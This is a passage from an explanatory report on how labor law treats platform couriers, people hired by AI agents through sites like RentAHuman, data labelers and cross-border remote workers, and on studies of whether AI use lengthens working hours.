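The companies adjusted in New York too. Uber and DoorDash moved the tip request to after checkout, where customers can more easily skip it, and companies limited how many couriers could log in at once. Mateescu (2024) writes in *New Technologies Require Thinking More Expansively About Protecting Workers* that they also increased surveillance and punished couriers for being slow. Mateescu gives no figures, but the incentive is plain enough, since a company loses more from a slow courier when it pays by the hour than when it pays by the delivery.

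### Delay and subcontractors

Spain decided early that delivery riders were employees but had trouble enforcing this. Its Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Glovo's riders were employees, and a Rider Law followed in 2021. Some companies changed their practices, but Glovo, the largest, kept using self-employed riders, as EUobserver reports. Social Europe's *EU pushes to reclassify platform workers, but how will platforms react?* describes a company that changed its operations just enough to argue that the law no longer applied, while keeping much the same control over its riders. A year after the law took effect, nobody had penalized that company. Glovo did not announce until December 2024 that it would start employing its riders. The Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from Glovo in contributions and fines.

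That sum is large, but it arrives late. A company that expects to pay years later, if at all, can use that time to win customers from competitors that employ their riders, while its own riders have to live on what they earn now.

Subcontracting lets a company avoid an employer's duties even where riders have employment contracts. The delivery company Lieferando had long employed its riders in Germany, but in July 2025 it announced that it would cut about 2,000 of those jobs and hand more deliveries to subcontractors. Uber Eats also relies on subcontracted fleets there. This is ordinary fissuring, and an app makes it easier because the platform can still direct each delivery through its software, no matter who signs the rider's contract.

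Reclassifying riders as employees does not help much in this situation, because a rider may already be employed on paper by a small firm that underreports hours, pays late or closes when an inspector visits. The rider needs a claim against the platform itself.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024. It applies to companies that use automated systems to organize paid work by individuals, whether online or in person, and wherever the company is based. It does not cover websites that only carry advertisements for services.

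Its main tool is a rebuttable presumption of employment. A courier who brings a claim must first point to facts that indicate direction and control, such as an app that fixes the price of each delivery and cuts off riders who refuse too many. The law then presumes an employment relationship, and the company, which holds the records, has to prove that none exists. National authorities must also start proceedings when they think a company may have misclassified someone. The presumption does not extend automatically to tax, criminal or social security cases. For contracts already running on December 2, 2026, it applies only from that date, so it creates no back pay for earlier years.

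National law decides which facts are enough to trigger the presumption of employment. The Commission's first draft, from December 2021, listed five criteria for the whole EU and triggered the presumption when a company met two of them. The final text has no list. A courier could therefore win in one country with evidence that would fail in another, although every state must make the presumption effective and may not leave workers with a heavier burden than before. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive* (2025) attributes the weakening of the presumption to the negotiations and to lobbying by platform companies.

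Winning employee status would bring the courier under the Working Time Directive and the national minimum wage, where there is one, but it would not settle whether the four hours of waiting count as working time. According to the preamble, the EU's Court of Justice treats standby as working time when it significantly restricts what a person can do in the meantime. A courier who loses access to the app after two refusals has a good argument under that test, and a stronger one than a courier who can ignore requests and go to the gym.

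The European Union requires member states to give people who work through an intermediary, such as a subcontractor, the same protection as those with a direct contract. This should include joint and several liability "where appropriate", a condition that gives governments considerable discretion. Under such liability, a rider could claim the full amount owed from either the subcontractor or the platform.

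The rules on algorithmic management are more specific, and most of them cover self-employed people too. A platform may not process data on a worker's emotional state, private conversations or likelihood of joining a union. It must explain what its systems monitor and how they affect pay and access to work. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account, and the worker must receive written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks.

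Mistakes in such decisions seem to be common. Simet and Bacciarelli, of the campaign group Human Rights Watch, describe its survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third had lost access to an account through an automated decision at least once. The platform later cleared the worker in nearly half of those cases, which would be around one in seven of all the workers surveyed. European regulators can already act on this without the new rules. In August 2026 the Dutch authorities fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

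EU member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. Only four of the 27 did so, Stawiska (2026) reports in the EUobserver article *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*. The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the rules in place. A day before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft.

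A government that implements a directive late can be fined. In 2025 the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for missing the deadline on a different directive, which protects whistleblowers. But a courier in Berlin generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company, so the presumption is of little use there until Germany implements the Platform Work Directive. Stawiska also reports that unions expect some countries to weaken their existing labor laws when they implement it. Under its own terms, the directive is not a valid ground for reducing protection that platform workers already have, but a government could give another ground.

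### The ILO's convention on platform work

The ILO's annual conference adopted a treaty on platform work, the Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, No. 193, on June 12, 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) gives the vote as 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States and New Zealand were among those voting against, according to HCAMag's *Gig workers win landmark global labour protections in ILO treaty*.

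The ILO's platform work convention covers more workers than most labor law does. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, explains that it applies to anyone who does paid work that a digital platform organizes or facilitates, "regardless of their classification of status in employment." A self-employed courier therefore has rights to a safe workplace, to prompt and full payment of what they are owed, and to information about automated systems. Article 9 requires governments to ensure that workers are classified correctly, based mainly on how the work is actually done and paid for. The ILO's 2006 recommendation contained the same principle, but only as guidance.

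The rules on pay still depend on employment status. Employees must receive at least the applicable minimum wage, not counting tips, and compensation for their expenses in line with national law. For self-employed workers, governments need only "give consideration" to a minimum, so a government could consider one, reject it and still comply. Even so, according to Ruwan Subasinghe, legal director of the International Transport Workers' Federation, no earlier ILO convention had provided for the possibility of a minimum for these workers.

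The convention does not directly address pay for waiting. Subasinghe writes that unpaid time can reach 40% of the hours platform workers put in, the same share as on the courier's shift. A country could ratify the convention, classify the courier as an employee, set a $15 hourly minimum wage and count only the six hours spent on jobs as working time. The company would then owe $90, so the $108 it paid would be lawful.

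Subasinghe argues that older treaties fill the gap. The ILO's Committee of Experts, which reviews how countries apply ILO treaties, has confirmed that the conventions of 1919 and 1930 entitle employees to pay for all the time they are at the employer's disposal. The argument is reasonable for employees in countries that have ratified those conventions. It is harder to make for workers who are free to decline any job, and platforms would certainly say that these workers are at nobody's disposal.

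The convention's rules on automated decisions are also open to dispute. When a platform withholds money or closes an account, the convention provides for a "review" with "appropriate human involvement." De Stefano takes this to mean that a person must be able to look at the facts and reverse the decision. He assisted the workers' side during the negotiations, and employers may well read the phrase more narrowly. The employers' and workers' spokespersons settled the final wording of several of these articles in closed talks, so courts will have little drafting history to consult.

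### The platforms' case

Platforms say that people choose this work for its flexibility, which they would lose as employees. Delano, a Luxembourg magazine, reported that after the EU agreed on its rules, Uber called for national laws that protect workers "while maintaining the independence they prefer." The EU accepts part of this argument in the preamble to the Platform Work Directive, which says that platform work can be an easy way into the labor market and that most people who do it have another job or source of income. A student who logs in for two hours on a rainy evening, when orders are plentiful, may benefit a lot from this arrangement.

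Employment law allows employers to let people choose their hours, but paying for every logged-in hour can make this too expensive. Suppose the company in the example has to pay $15 per logged-in hour but has only $108 to spend on a shift's worth of deliveries. It can pay for 7.2 hours, so it has to restrict log-ins until the same six hours of deliveries take only 7.2 hours of couriers' time. Logged-in hours across the workforce fall by 28%. The total number of deliveries stays the same, and the lost hours are ones couriers spent waiting unpaid, but some couriers will open the app and find that they cannot work. New York's limits on log-ins are what we would expect from this arithmetic.

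Whether workers would accept the exchange is partly an empirical question. In the group session that Binns and colleagues held with 15 drivers, one suggested that Uber should advise people which hours to work so that they would spend less time waiting, and another agreed. The participants belonged to a campaigning organization and cannot speak for all drivers, but the suggestion at least shows that freedom to log in at any time is of little value to a driver who then has to wait for work.

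The company could also cover the missing $42 by raising prices, which would add $3.50 to each delivery if the courier makes 12 in the shift. Some customers would stop ordering, so couriers would have fewer deliveries to share. This loss of work is the stronger half of the platforms' argument, and the evidence on it is mixed. Economists at the Mercatus Center, a research group that generally favors free markets, estimated in 2024 that AB5 reduced self-employment by about 10% in the occupations it covered and total employment in them by about 4%. If that is right, jobs did not replace many of the lost contracts. App-based drivers were largely outside this test because Proposition 22 exempted them.

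In the UK, by contrast, giving Uber drivers worker status did not end the work. Uber had an estimated 40,000 drivers there in 2016 and about 100,000 by the time of the study by Binns and colleagues, several years after it had started treating them as workers. But Uber never began paying for waiting time, so the growth is little evidence of what would happen if it had to.

### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

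Companies that use AI agents also have a motive to avoid labor costs, though it is probably weaker than it was for platforms. Paying the courier the minimum wage for their full hours would add $42 to a $108 shift, or 39%. At the help desk, where people already earned the market wage, payroll tax added less than 8%. Platform companies' prices depended heavily on staying outside labor law, so it made sense for them to spend five years in court or $200 million on a ballot measure. Most buyers of AI agents have less reason to fight labor law, because the software is cheap whether or not the law applies.

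Slow lawmaking would be a bigger problem for AI agents than it has been for platform work. The European Commission proposed its platform work directive in December 2021, and five years later 23 of 27 countries had not fully implemented it. Couriers' work changed little in that time, so the rules will still fit it. If legislators take five years to regulate AI agents, their rules will cover products that are no longer sold.

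Reclassification, the main legal remedy for platform workers, cannot apply when an AI agent does the whole job, because there is no person to reclassify. By definition, the new Platform Work Directive covers "the organisation of work performed by individuals," and the new Convention 193 covers work performed by persons. A company that replaced its couriers with delivery robots would have no platform workers under either text, and a judge could not change that by considering the facts of the work rather than the contract.

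Reclassification may even speed up the switch to machines, as Estlund warned. If a robot could make the courier's deliveries for $130 a day, replacing the courier would save the company money once it owes $150 a day, but not while it pays $108. That $42 gap is much larger than the one labor law created at the help desk. In both cases, though, keeping people's pay low would not prevent their replacement by a machine whose price keeps falling.

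The platform cases still apply when people do some of the work. A company may use an agent for most of a task and pay people by the piece to fix its mistakes, or an agent may hire people through a platform. Those people can be misclassified, and a court can correct that. Like couriers, people who must stay available in case an agent fails, but are paid only when it does, will have one hourly rate if only time spent on tasks is counted and a lower one if waiting is included.

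The rules on algorithmic management suggest another approach, because they depend on how a company uses its software and not on the worker's legal status. Legislators could regulate AI agents in the same way without first finding an employment relationship. As written, though, the rules protect people whose work is managed by software and don't extend to those it replaces. The Commission must review the Platform Work Directive by December 2029, with particular attention to the use of intermediaries and the effectiveness of the presumption of employment. Neither subject covers couriers who have lost their jobs to robots by then.

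## What protects the people whom AI agents hire or depend on?

AI agents can't collect a parcel or look through a shop window, so they need people for such jobs. AI developers also depend on people who label training data, check AI output, or take over when a machine gets stuck. Labor law can protect all these workers because they are human, but in practice their protection depends on whether they have an employer and which country they work in.

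### RentAHuman

RentAHuman is an online marketplace where AI agents can hire people. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched it on February 1, 2026. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026) explains how it works. A developer connects an agent to the site, and the agent searches people's profiles by location, skill and hourly rate. It can message one person or post a "bounty," a public offer of a task and a price. People can post bounties too. The platform holds the money in escrow until the worker sends proof, such as a geotagged photo, and the client accepts it.

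By March 11, more than 590,000 people had signed up, and there were 11,300 active bounties. Tani said more than 5,500 jobs had been done, about one for every 107 people registered. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* page now advertises over 787,000 profiles but gives no number for completed tasks.

A bounty marked "completed" is weak evidence that anyone earned money. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 bounties on February 20. Requesters had marked 37 of them as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker hired. Across the whole sample, requesters had filled less than 3% of the 12,049 places on offer. The company's revenue is not clear evidence of paid work either. Y Combinator, a startup investor that backs the company, says in its profile *RentAHuman* that revenue reached $20,000 a month within two weeks of launch. About 2,000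 people paying $9.99 for a verified account would produce that much even if nobody completed a task.

Many of the clients are probably people. About a third of the February bounties came through software channels built for agents, but people can use those too. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited 981 listings from May 31, all but one of them on RentAHuman, and requesters had already canceled 531. Of the 779 that advertised a real task, 72 carried a label linking the requester to an agent or bot. Those labels are unreliable, since RentAHuman's February data labeled 300 of the 303 posters "human," including nearly everyone who posted through software. As a result, a worker often cannot tell what kind of client is hiring.

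### Who owes the money for one task?

In March 2026 an agent called Lobsty Klawfman hired Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez, a content creator in Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, for $270 to release a lobster into the sea and film it. Alvarez rented a dinghy, let the lobster go and posted the footage. He then complained that he had spent two days on the job without getting paid. According to Wilkins, in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like …*, the agent's anonymous operators said they had sent the money and that the platform might have failed to deliver it.

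The agent cannot owe Alvarez anything because it is not a legal person. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, lists three parties that might be responsible instead: the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, and the platform.

The best claim is probably against whoever used the agent. In nearly every US state, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets a program make a contract for its user, even if the user never looks at the deal. Here the operators were also closely involved. Their agent could not see video, so they told it that the footage missed the moment of release, and it then scolded Alvarez. The operators said the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, but Anthropic made no promise to Alvarez by supplying the model.

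RentAHuman might be liable if it took the $270 into escrow and broke its promise to pass the money on. Marketplaces usually try to exclude any wider duty. Taskrabbit's *Global Terms of Service*, for example, rule out an employment relationship between the worker and either Taskrabbit or the client.

So if the money never arrived, Alvarez seems to have a sound claim, but he may not know the names of the people who owe him, and a lawsuit would cost more than the claim is worth. Someone whom the client never formally accepts is worse off. Escrow doesn't help if the client can get the work done at the application stage. One of the two researchers, Mehta or Deshkumar, applied for a bounty that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the client never accepted the application and paid nothing.

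### Who could be the employer?

In *AI is hiring*, Mixon (2026), a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, asks who the employer is if an agent books someone to take pictures inside a warehouse and that person breaks an ankle. The FLSA's definition of an employer includes any person "acting directly or indirectly in the interest of an employer." The agent isn't a person in this sense, but the business that runs it is, so the business can still be an employer when software gives the orders. The worker still has to show that the relationship is employment.

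As a one-off, the lobster job looks like a contract for a result, and it would probably not count as employment under the test the US Department of Labor proposed in February 2026. The payroll firm Slasify summarizes the test's two main factors as the hiring party's control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss. Klawfman specified the result and insisted on video, but Alvarez found his own boat and had his own trade as a content creator. He was also free to finish quickly and keep the difference.

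Detailed instructions from software can change whether a worker counts as a contractor or an employee, as they can for couriers. The law firm Bodman warns companies about this in *Use of AI Tools to manage ICs Carries Risk of Reclassification* (2026). RentAHuman has taken part in an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. If an agent there gave the same attendant 45 hours of shifts a week and told them what to do, the laundromat's owner would look like an ordinary employer who owed five hours of overtime pay each week.

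More than one company can legally employ the same worker at once. Elmore, Griffith and Pandya studied 32 contracts between leading US temp agencies and their clients in blue-collar work. The contracts often gave the client enough control to count as an employer, yet courts and government agencies still need long inquiries to decide whether the client shares the temp agency's duties. An AI agent adds a software vendor to this arrangement. Discrimination law offers a rough precedent. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes the case of Derek Mobley, who applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and got none. He sued Workday on the theory that it had acted as the employers' "agent," and a federal judge let that theory proceed in July 2024. A vendor whose software only passes on a client's instructions would be harder to hold liable under wage law.

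Courts disagree even about drivers who complete thousands of trips. According to the JURIST commentary, an Amsterdam appeals court ruled in January 2026 that Uber drivers were not in the same position as their UK counterparts, and France's top court reversed its earlier view in July 2025 after Uber changed its app. Few people would go through such litigation over a single errand.

### Does a minimum wage apply to a fixed price?

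A fixed price does not exempt an employer from the minimum wage. Suppose an employee did the lobster job in an American city with a $15 minimum. The $270 would cover 18 hours of work. Two eight-hour days would come to $16.88 an hour, which is lawful, but two ten-hour days would come to $13.50, and the employer would owe another $30. The cost of the dinghy could matter too, because US employers generally may not make employees bear equipment costs that push their pay below the minimum.

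If the employee received nothing for 16 hours, the minimum wage would come to $240, less than the $270 in the contract. Employee status would still help the worker collect the money, since a labor inspector can pursue unpaid wages for someone who can't afford to sue.

The lobster job was also unusually well paid. Mehta and Deshkumar found a median price of $25 per worker, and 86.5% of bounties had a fixed price. At $15 an hour, $25 covers 100 minutes. For $25, a task with an hour's work and 30 minutes of travel each way pays $12.50 an hour. The worker may also have to spend time proving that the job is done, and the advertised price does not show how long any of this takes. YeckehZaare found that 37% of the 779 tasks required photographs and 19% required work, availability or evidence on more than one occasion.

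Wage protections can cover short jobs when the employer is identifiable. In Japan, a student used an app to book a single restaurant shift, and the restaurant canceled it the day before. In December 2025 a Tokyo court ordered the restaurant to pay the 6,800 yen (about $45) in wages that the student claimed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Japan* (2025). The student knew which restaurant to sue, whereas a worker on RentAHuman may know only the hirer's display name.

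### The people behind AI services

Data labelers tag images, rate answers or write examples to help AI developers train models. Companies such as Clickworker and Appen pay them a few cents for a simple task, as AlgorithmWatch's *A dollar for your face* reports. At three cents a label, a worker has to finish one every 15 seconds to earn the US federal minimum of $7.25 an hour. A worker who spends 15 minutes of each hour looking for tasks has to finish one every 11 seconds to earn the same wage.

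Pay can be far higher when the client hires by the hour. YeckehZaare had three people read and label the RentAHuman listings and paid them $37 an hour on average. Their hourly rate was the same for confusing listings as for easy ones. A labeler paid by the task loses money when instructions are unclear, especially if the client rejects the result. The data-labeling company HumanSignal, for instance, classifies its workers as independent contractors and pays for a task only after verifying that they did it accurately.

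The *Participation Agreement* for Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, requires workers to agree that they are independent contractors and that they are responsible for complying with "maximum working hours regulations." For employees, that responsibility normally falls on the employer, who has to track their hours and keep them within the legal limit. Someone who labels data for 25 hours a week on each of two sites works 50 hours, and neither company has to add up the total.

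Courts can look past these contract terms only if a worker brings a case, and some workers cannot safely do so because they use someone else's account. In AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters contacted a dealer in accounts for Outlier, a platform for AI-training work. The dealer began to register one with a Spanish phone number and software that made the connection appear to come from a home in Spain. A buyer has no contract in their own name and would have to admit to the deception to complain about unpaid work.

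### Which country's law applies?

Remote work lets employers use people in one country to staff a counter or operate a machine in another. 404 Media reports that Sansan Chicken, a restaurant in New York, has a cashier who takes orders over Zoom. A person could also remotely help a delivery robot off a curb. An AI agent might handle routine orders or trips and call for a human only when something goes wrong.

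Wage and hour law generally follows the worker's location, not the customer's or the machine's. The FLSA's minimum wage and overtime rules do not apply to work done in a workplace abroad, even if the employer is American. If a cashier in Manila serves customers in New York, Philippine law sets the wage floor and the limits on hours.

EU law reaches a similar result. The Rome I Regulation lets an employer and employee choose which country's law governs their contract, but their choice cannot remove the mandatory protections of the law that would otherwise apply, which is normally the law of the country where the employee usually works. If a German company employs an operator in Portugal to control robots in Berlin, the operator would normally be entitled to Portugal's minimum wage, which is well below Germany's. Both countries must follow the Working Time Directive, so a company that moves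 the job within the EU can save money on pay but cannot avoid the basic limits on hours. EU rules on posted workers give employees sent to work in Germany temporarily a right to German pay rates, but they do not cover an operator who stays in Portugal and connects by video.

Hiring people abroad can save an employer much more than avoiding payroll tax. If people abroad staffed the help desk in the earlier example for $4 an hour, 168 hours would cost $672 a week instead of $2,520. The employer would save $1,848, nearly ten times the $193 in US payroll tax. Most of that gap comes from lower wages abroad, but the minimum wage would prohibit paying staff $4 an hour in New York.

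Lunchtime in New York is around midnight in Manila, so a cashier in Manila who serves New York's daytime customers would also have to work at night. The health reasons for limiting night work apply fully to that cashier, but New York's regulators have no authority over the shift.

Cross-border platforms could apply each country's rules if they had to. RentAHuman already screens workers by country. The JURIST commentary gives a first-hand account of signing up from Iran and being told that bounties were not available there. A platform that screens this way can also apply each country's minimum wage. Novaes (2026) notes in *From invisibility to protection* that ILO Convention 193 leaves open whether a worker is entitled to that wage.

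### How much of this work is there?

AI agents still hire very few people directly. RentAHuman had 5,500 jobs in its first weeks, many of which may have come from human clients, while the EU alone has about 43 million platform workers. Its rivals had almost no listings. In May, YeckehZaare found one on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans, and an August check found no open listings on Human Pages and four on GoHireHumans. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions against generalizing from the early RentAHuman data until researchers have repeated the measurements on other platforms and over time.

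Data work is a more plausible source of growth. In the Soziopolis interview *The more AI progresses, the greater the need for human labor* (2024), sociologist Antonio Casilli describes workers who complete hundreds of sentences to help train systems like ChatGPT, and argues that better AI will require more such labor. The interview predates most of today's agents, and its description of the work does not show that total hours are rising.

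RentAHuman's founders also predict more human work, though they have an interest in saying so. The company now collects data for AI and robotics firms, including recordings of people doing household chores. This is evidence that agents and robots create some demand for human work, but that demand may not last, because a robot's maker needs fewer videos of people folding laundry once the robot has learned to do it.

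## Do people work longer when they work with AI?

Far more people use AI in their own jobs than do tasks for an AI agent. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), about a third of these workers said they completed tasks one to two hours faster. An employee who finishes early can stop or take on more work. Working-time law doesn't determine which happens, but it limits how long the day can get if the work keeps coming.

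The evidence is mixed. US time diaries show longer working hours in the occupations where AI is most useful, but Danish payroll records show no change in hours among people who use chatbots.

### Longer hours in US time diaries

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses the American Time Use Survey, in which one person per household records the previous day in 15-minute steps. Such a diary can capture evening work that isn't recorded on a timesheet. The sample covers 124,385 people from 2004 to 2023 and excludes the technology sector because the study is about people who use AI, not people who build it. The average respondent worked 35.2 hours a week.

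The diaries do not show whether anyone used AI, so Jiang and colleagues estimated how closely AI matched each occupation. They took the most-cited 1% of US AI patents from each year and had one of OpenAI's GPT models compare each patent with each occupation's official list of tasks. The model gave every pair a score from 1 to 10. An occupation's exposure is the sum of its scores over five years of patents:

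exposure of occupation *o* in year *t* = Σ score(*o*, *i*), for all AI patents *i* granted from year *t* − 4 to year *t*

They then ranked the occupations from 1 to 100, with computer systems managers and management analysts near the top and dancers, barbers and meat packers near the bottom.

Over the two decades, people in occupations at the 75th percentile of AI exposure worked 2.25 hours a week more than similar people in occupations at the 25th. But a management analyst's job differs from a barber's in many ways besides their exposure to AI. When Jiang and colleagues compared each occupation with itself as its exposure changed, the difference fell to 1.15 hours a week.

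A separate index ranks occupations by how much generative AI could help with their tasks. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, hours rose faster from 2022 to 2023 in the higher-ranked occupations. Each additional percentile was associated with another 0.075 hours of work a week, so the difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 3.75 hours. The same gap in rank was associated with a 3.85-hour fall in leisure. News reports such as the one in Blanquivioletas give 3.15 hours of extra work, presumably from an earlier draft of the paper.

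An extra 3.75 hours a week is a very large effect for a single year. Jiang and colleagues' statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 6.6 hours, so the true figure could be much smaller. Even in late 2024, only 26.4% of employed Americans had used the technology at work, according to a survey cited in *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026). If the share of users in 2023 were 40 percentage points higher at the 75th percentile than at the 25th, and only users' hours changed, each user would have had to work more than nine extra hours a week.

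That is hard to believe. Either the true effect is near the bottom of the range, or something else lengthened hours in office jobs that year. The comparison includes only one earlier year, 2022, so it cannot show whether hours in the occupations were already diverging.

The increase appeared only in occupations where people usually worked fewer than 45 hours a week. Jiang and colleagues conclude that AI lengthens moderate workweeks but not the longest ones. But the sample included only 925 people in occupations with longer hours, too few to rule out a substantial increase. A 48-hour limit matters most for this group.

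### Why would a faster tool lengthen the week?

Jiang and colleagues use a standard economic model in which an employer cannot fully observe an employee's effort and therefore ties part of the pay to results:

pay = fixed amount + *β* × output

The employee works more when an hour of effort produces more output or when *β*, the employee's share of that output, is higher. AI can affect both. It can also change how well off employees are, which influences how much leisure they take.

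Productivity is the simplest of these channels. If an analyst can write two reports in the time one used to take, an extra hour of work is worth more to the analyst and the employer. To test this, Jiang and colleagues separated AI that helps with an occupation's tasks from AI that replaces them. Bank tellers and data entry clerks, for instance, are highly exposed to AI but get little help from it. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of how much AI helps an occupation was associated with 2.8 more hours of work a week. Hourly pay also rose by 0.34% per percentile. If people were working longer mainly because AI could replace them, their pay would more likely have stagnated.

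Monitoring works through *β*. When software measures effort more accurately, the measured results depend less on luck, so an employer can tie more of the pay to them. Jiang and colleagues studied 65 occupations that people could do from home when the pandemic began in 2020. After that, employees in the occupations best suited to AI surveillance worked 2.2 hours a week more than those in occupations at the 25th percentile. The study found no such relationship among self-employed people, who have no boss to watch them. This makes the monitoring result more convincing than the ChatGPT one, though it concerns surveillance software, not the chatbots or agents that people use to do their work.

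The remaining channel is bargaining power. People who become better off usually want more free time, so employees who received most of the gains from AI should work less than their higher productivity alone would suggest. The results fit this. In places and occupations with the most vacancies per job, where employers have to compete for staff, the increase in hours was 2.9 hours smaller, which is about the size of the average increase. Where employment was spread across more employers, the increase was only 0.75 hours smaller, and the statistical evidence for this difference was weaker.

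Competition for customers also matters. If rival firms all adopt the same tools, they may have to pass the savings on through lower prices or faster service, which leaves less to share with employees. Hours rose less where firms faced weaker competition, although only one of the two measures of competition gave a clear result.

Employees get some of the gains from AI, since their hourly pay rises. But in 2.6 million reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers, those in occupations more exposed to AI were slightly less satisfied, by 0.026 points on a five-point scale. They also complained roughly 9% more often about surveillance. At publicly listed companies, each extra weekly hour that the model predicted for employees was associated with a return on assets about 0.26 percentage points higher. Jiang and colleagues conclude that firms or consumers often capture the gains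 where workers have little bargaining power. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they never observe how any one company divided its gains.

Employment did not fall in the occupations more exposed to AI, so people were probably not working longer to cover for laid-off colleagues. The data end in 2023, before companies had agents like Grok Bot.

### No change in Danish payroll records

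*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) identifies AI users through a survey of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, software developers and customer support specialists. It matches their answers to monthly government records of their earnings and hours, then compares users with non-users before and after chatbots arrived.

People who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, so Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbots with workers whose employers didn't. With encouragement, 83% of workers used chatbots, compared with 47% without it. If chatbots changed working hours, the change should have been larger where employers encouraged their use.

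Neither comparison showed any effect on hours or earnings. The records ran to June 2024, and the results ruled out average effects larger than 1%. A later version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), uses records up to December 2024 and rules out effects above 2%, or 48 minutes in a 40-hour week. According to a summary of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the result also holds for intensive users, early adopters and occupations with flexible pay.

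The increase of 3.75 hours in the US diaries was almost 11% of average working time, more than five times the largest effect consistent with the Danish records. Part of this difference may come from what each source counts. The Danish figures come from the tax authorities' records of each job. If a salaried teacher spends an extra hour every evening checking AI-written worksheets and nobody reports it, the recorded hours stay the same, whereas an American teacher's diary would include that hour. Both results could therefore be right if much of the extra work is unrecorded, but neither study can show that it is. Whether an employer would have to pay for such an hour is a separate legal question.

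In the Danish survey, users estimated that chatbots saved them 2.8% of their working time, or about 67 minutes in a 40-hour week. Only 3% to 7% of the productivity gain reached them as higher earnings. For someone earning $50,000 a year, the time saved is worth $1,400, of which the employee would receive between $42 and $98. Recorded hours didn't fall either, so employees didn't receive the rest as a shorter official week. Some of the saved time may have made their days easier, and some may have gone into new work, since chatbots had created new tasks for 8.4% of workers.

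### More leisure at home

People seem to use the time AI saves them differently at home than at work. Blank and colleagues studied web browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 US households from 2021 to 2024. Households that started using ChatGPT spent more time on leisure sites and no less on productive activities such as job searches and education. They used ChatGPT mostly for productive activities, so Blank and colleagues infer that it helped people finish these sooner and left more time for leisure.

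A family that starts using ChatGPT because a child has left for college might have more free time anyway. To separate the effect of ChatGPT from changes like this, Blank and colleagues used each household's browsing in 2021 to predict which households would adopt it. They estimate that adoption increased leisure browsing by about 150 log points, to roughly four and a half times what it would otherwise have been.

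The size of that estimate should be treated with caution. A household one standard deviation higher on the 2021 measure was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT, and the method attributes the whole difference in leisure between such households to that small difference in adoption. If heavy users of search and news sites were shifting toward online entertainment for some other reason, the method would multiply that shift about 40 times. The data also leave out phones and offline activity, so a household could spend more time browsing for fun and still have less leisure in total.

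Even so, the contrast with paid work makes sense. At home, nobody assigns another task when a form takes five minutes instead of 20.

### How the work expands

Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley saw saved time turn into more work at a US technology company with about 200 employees. They described their ongoing research in Harvard Business Review in February 2026. Ye said in an interview with Counts that it involved eight months of regular visits to the company, observation of meetings and daily work, and more than 40 interviews.

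Employees took on tasks they would once have left to someone else or not attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, and ran AI processes in the background. Some ran several agents at once. Ye and Ranganathan wrote that employees "extended work into more hours of the day, often without being asked."

That last point is a problem for working-time law, which mostly assumes that the employer decides when people work. An employee who sends a prompt over lunch to keep an agent busy gives up part of a break without being asked to. But this extra work may not stay voluntary. Ye warned that managers can come to treat the extra output as normal, so that people have to keep working at the new pace.

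The time-tracking company Hubstaff commissioned a poll that fits this account. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) reports that 46% of AI users said they were expected to handle more after they started using AI. Only 26% said they used the time they saved for additional tasks.

The Berkeley study helps explain how AI could lengthen the workday, but it cannot show how often this happens. It covers one technology company where everyone had access to AI, and it does not compare that company with a similar one that lacked AI. A growing company can also get busier for reasons unrelated to AI.

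### ActivTrak's 90 minutes

In October 2026 a much larger dataset seemed to confirm the pattern. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reports that the software company ActivTrak analyzed the computer activity of 9,140 office workers at 467 companies from April to September. The workday span averaged 7.6 hours for people who did not use AI and between 8.4 and 9.1 hours for the groups that did. The headline figure of 90 minutes comes from the largest gap.

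A span is the time from the first activity of the day to the last. Someone who answers an email at 7:54 a.m. and closes a document at 5 p.m. has a span of 9.1 hours, whether they worked the whole time or spent two hours at the gym. Span therefore does not measure hours worked, though a longer span may still mean less rest.

The comparison is also weak evidence about cause, because people with long days have more tasks on which to try AI. They can also more easily meet ActivTrak's definition of a heavy user, which requires more than 45 minutes of AI use a day across at least five sessions. Heavy users did 18 minutes more after-hours work than non-users, but it made up almost the same share of their work (32.3%, compared with 31.9% for non-users).

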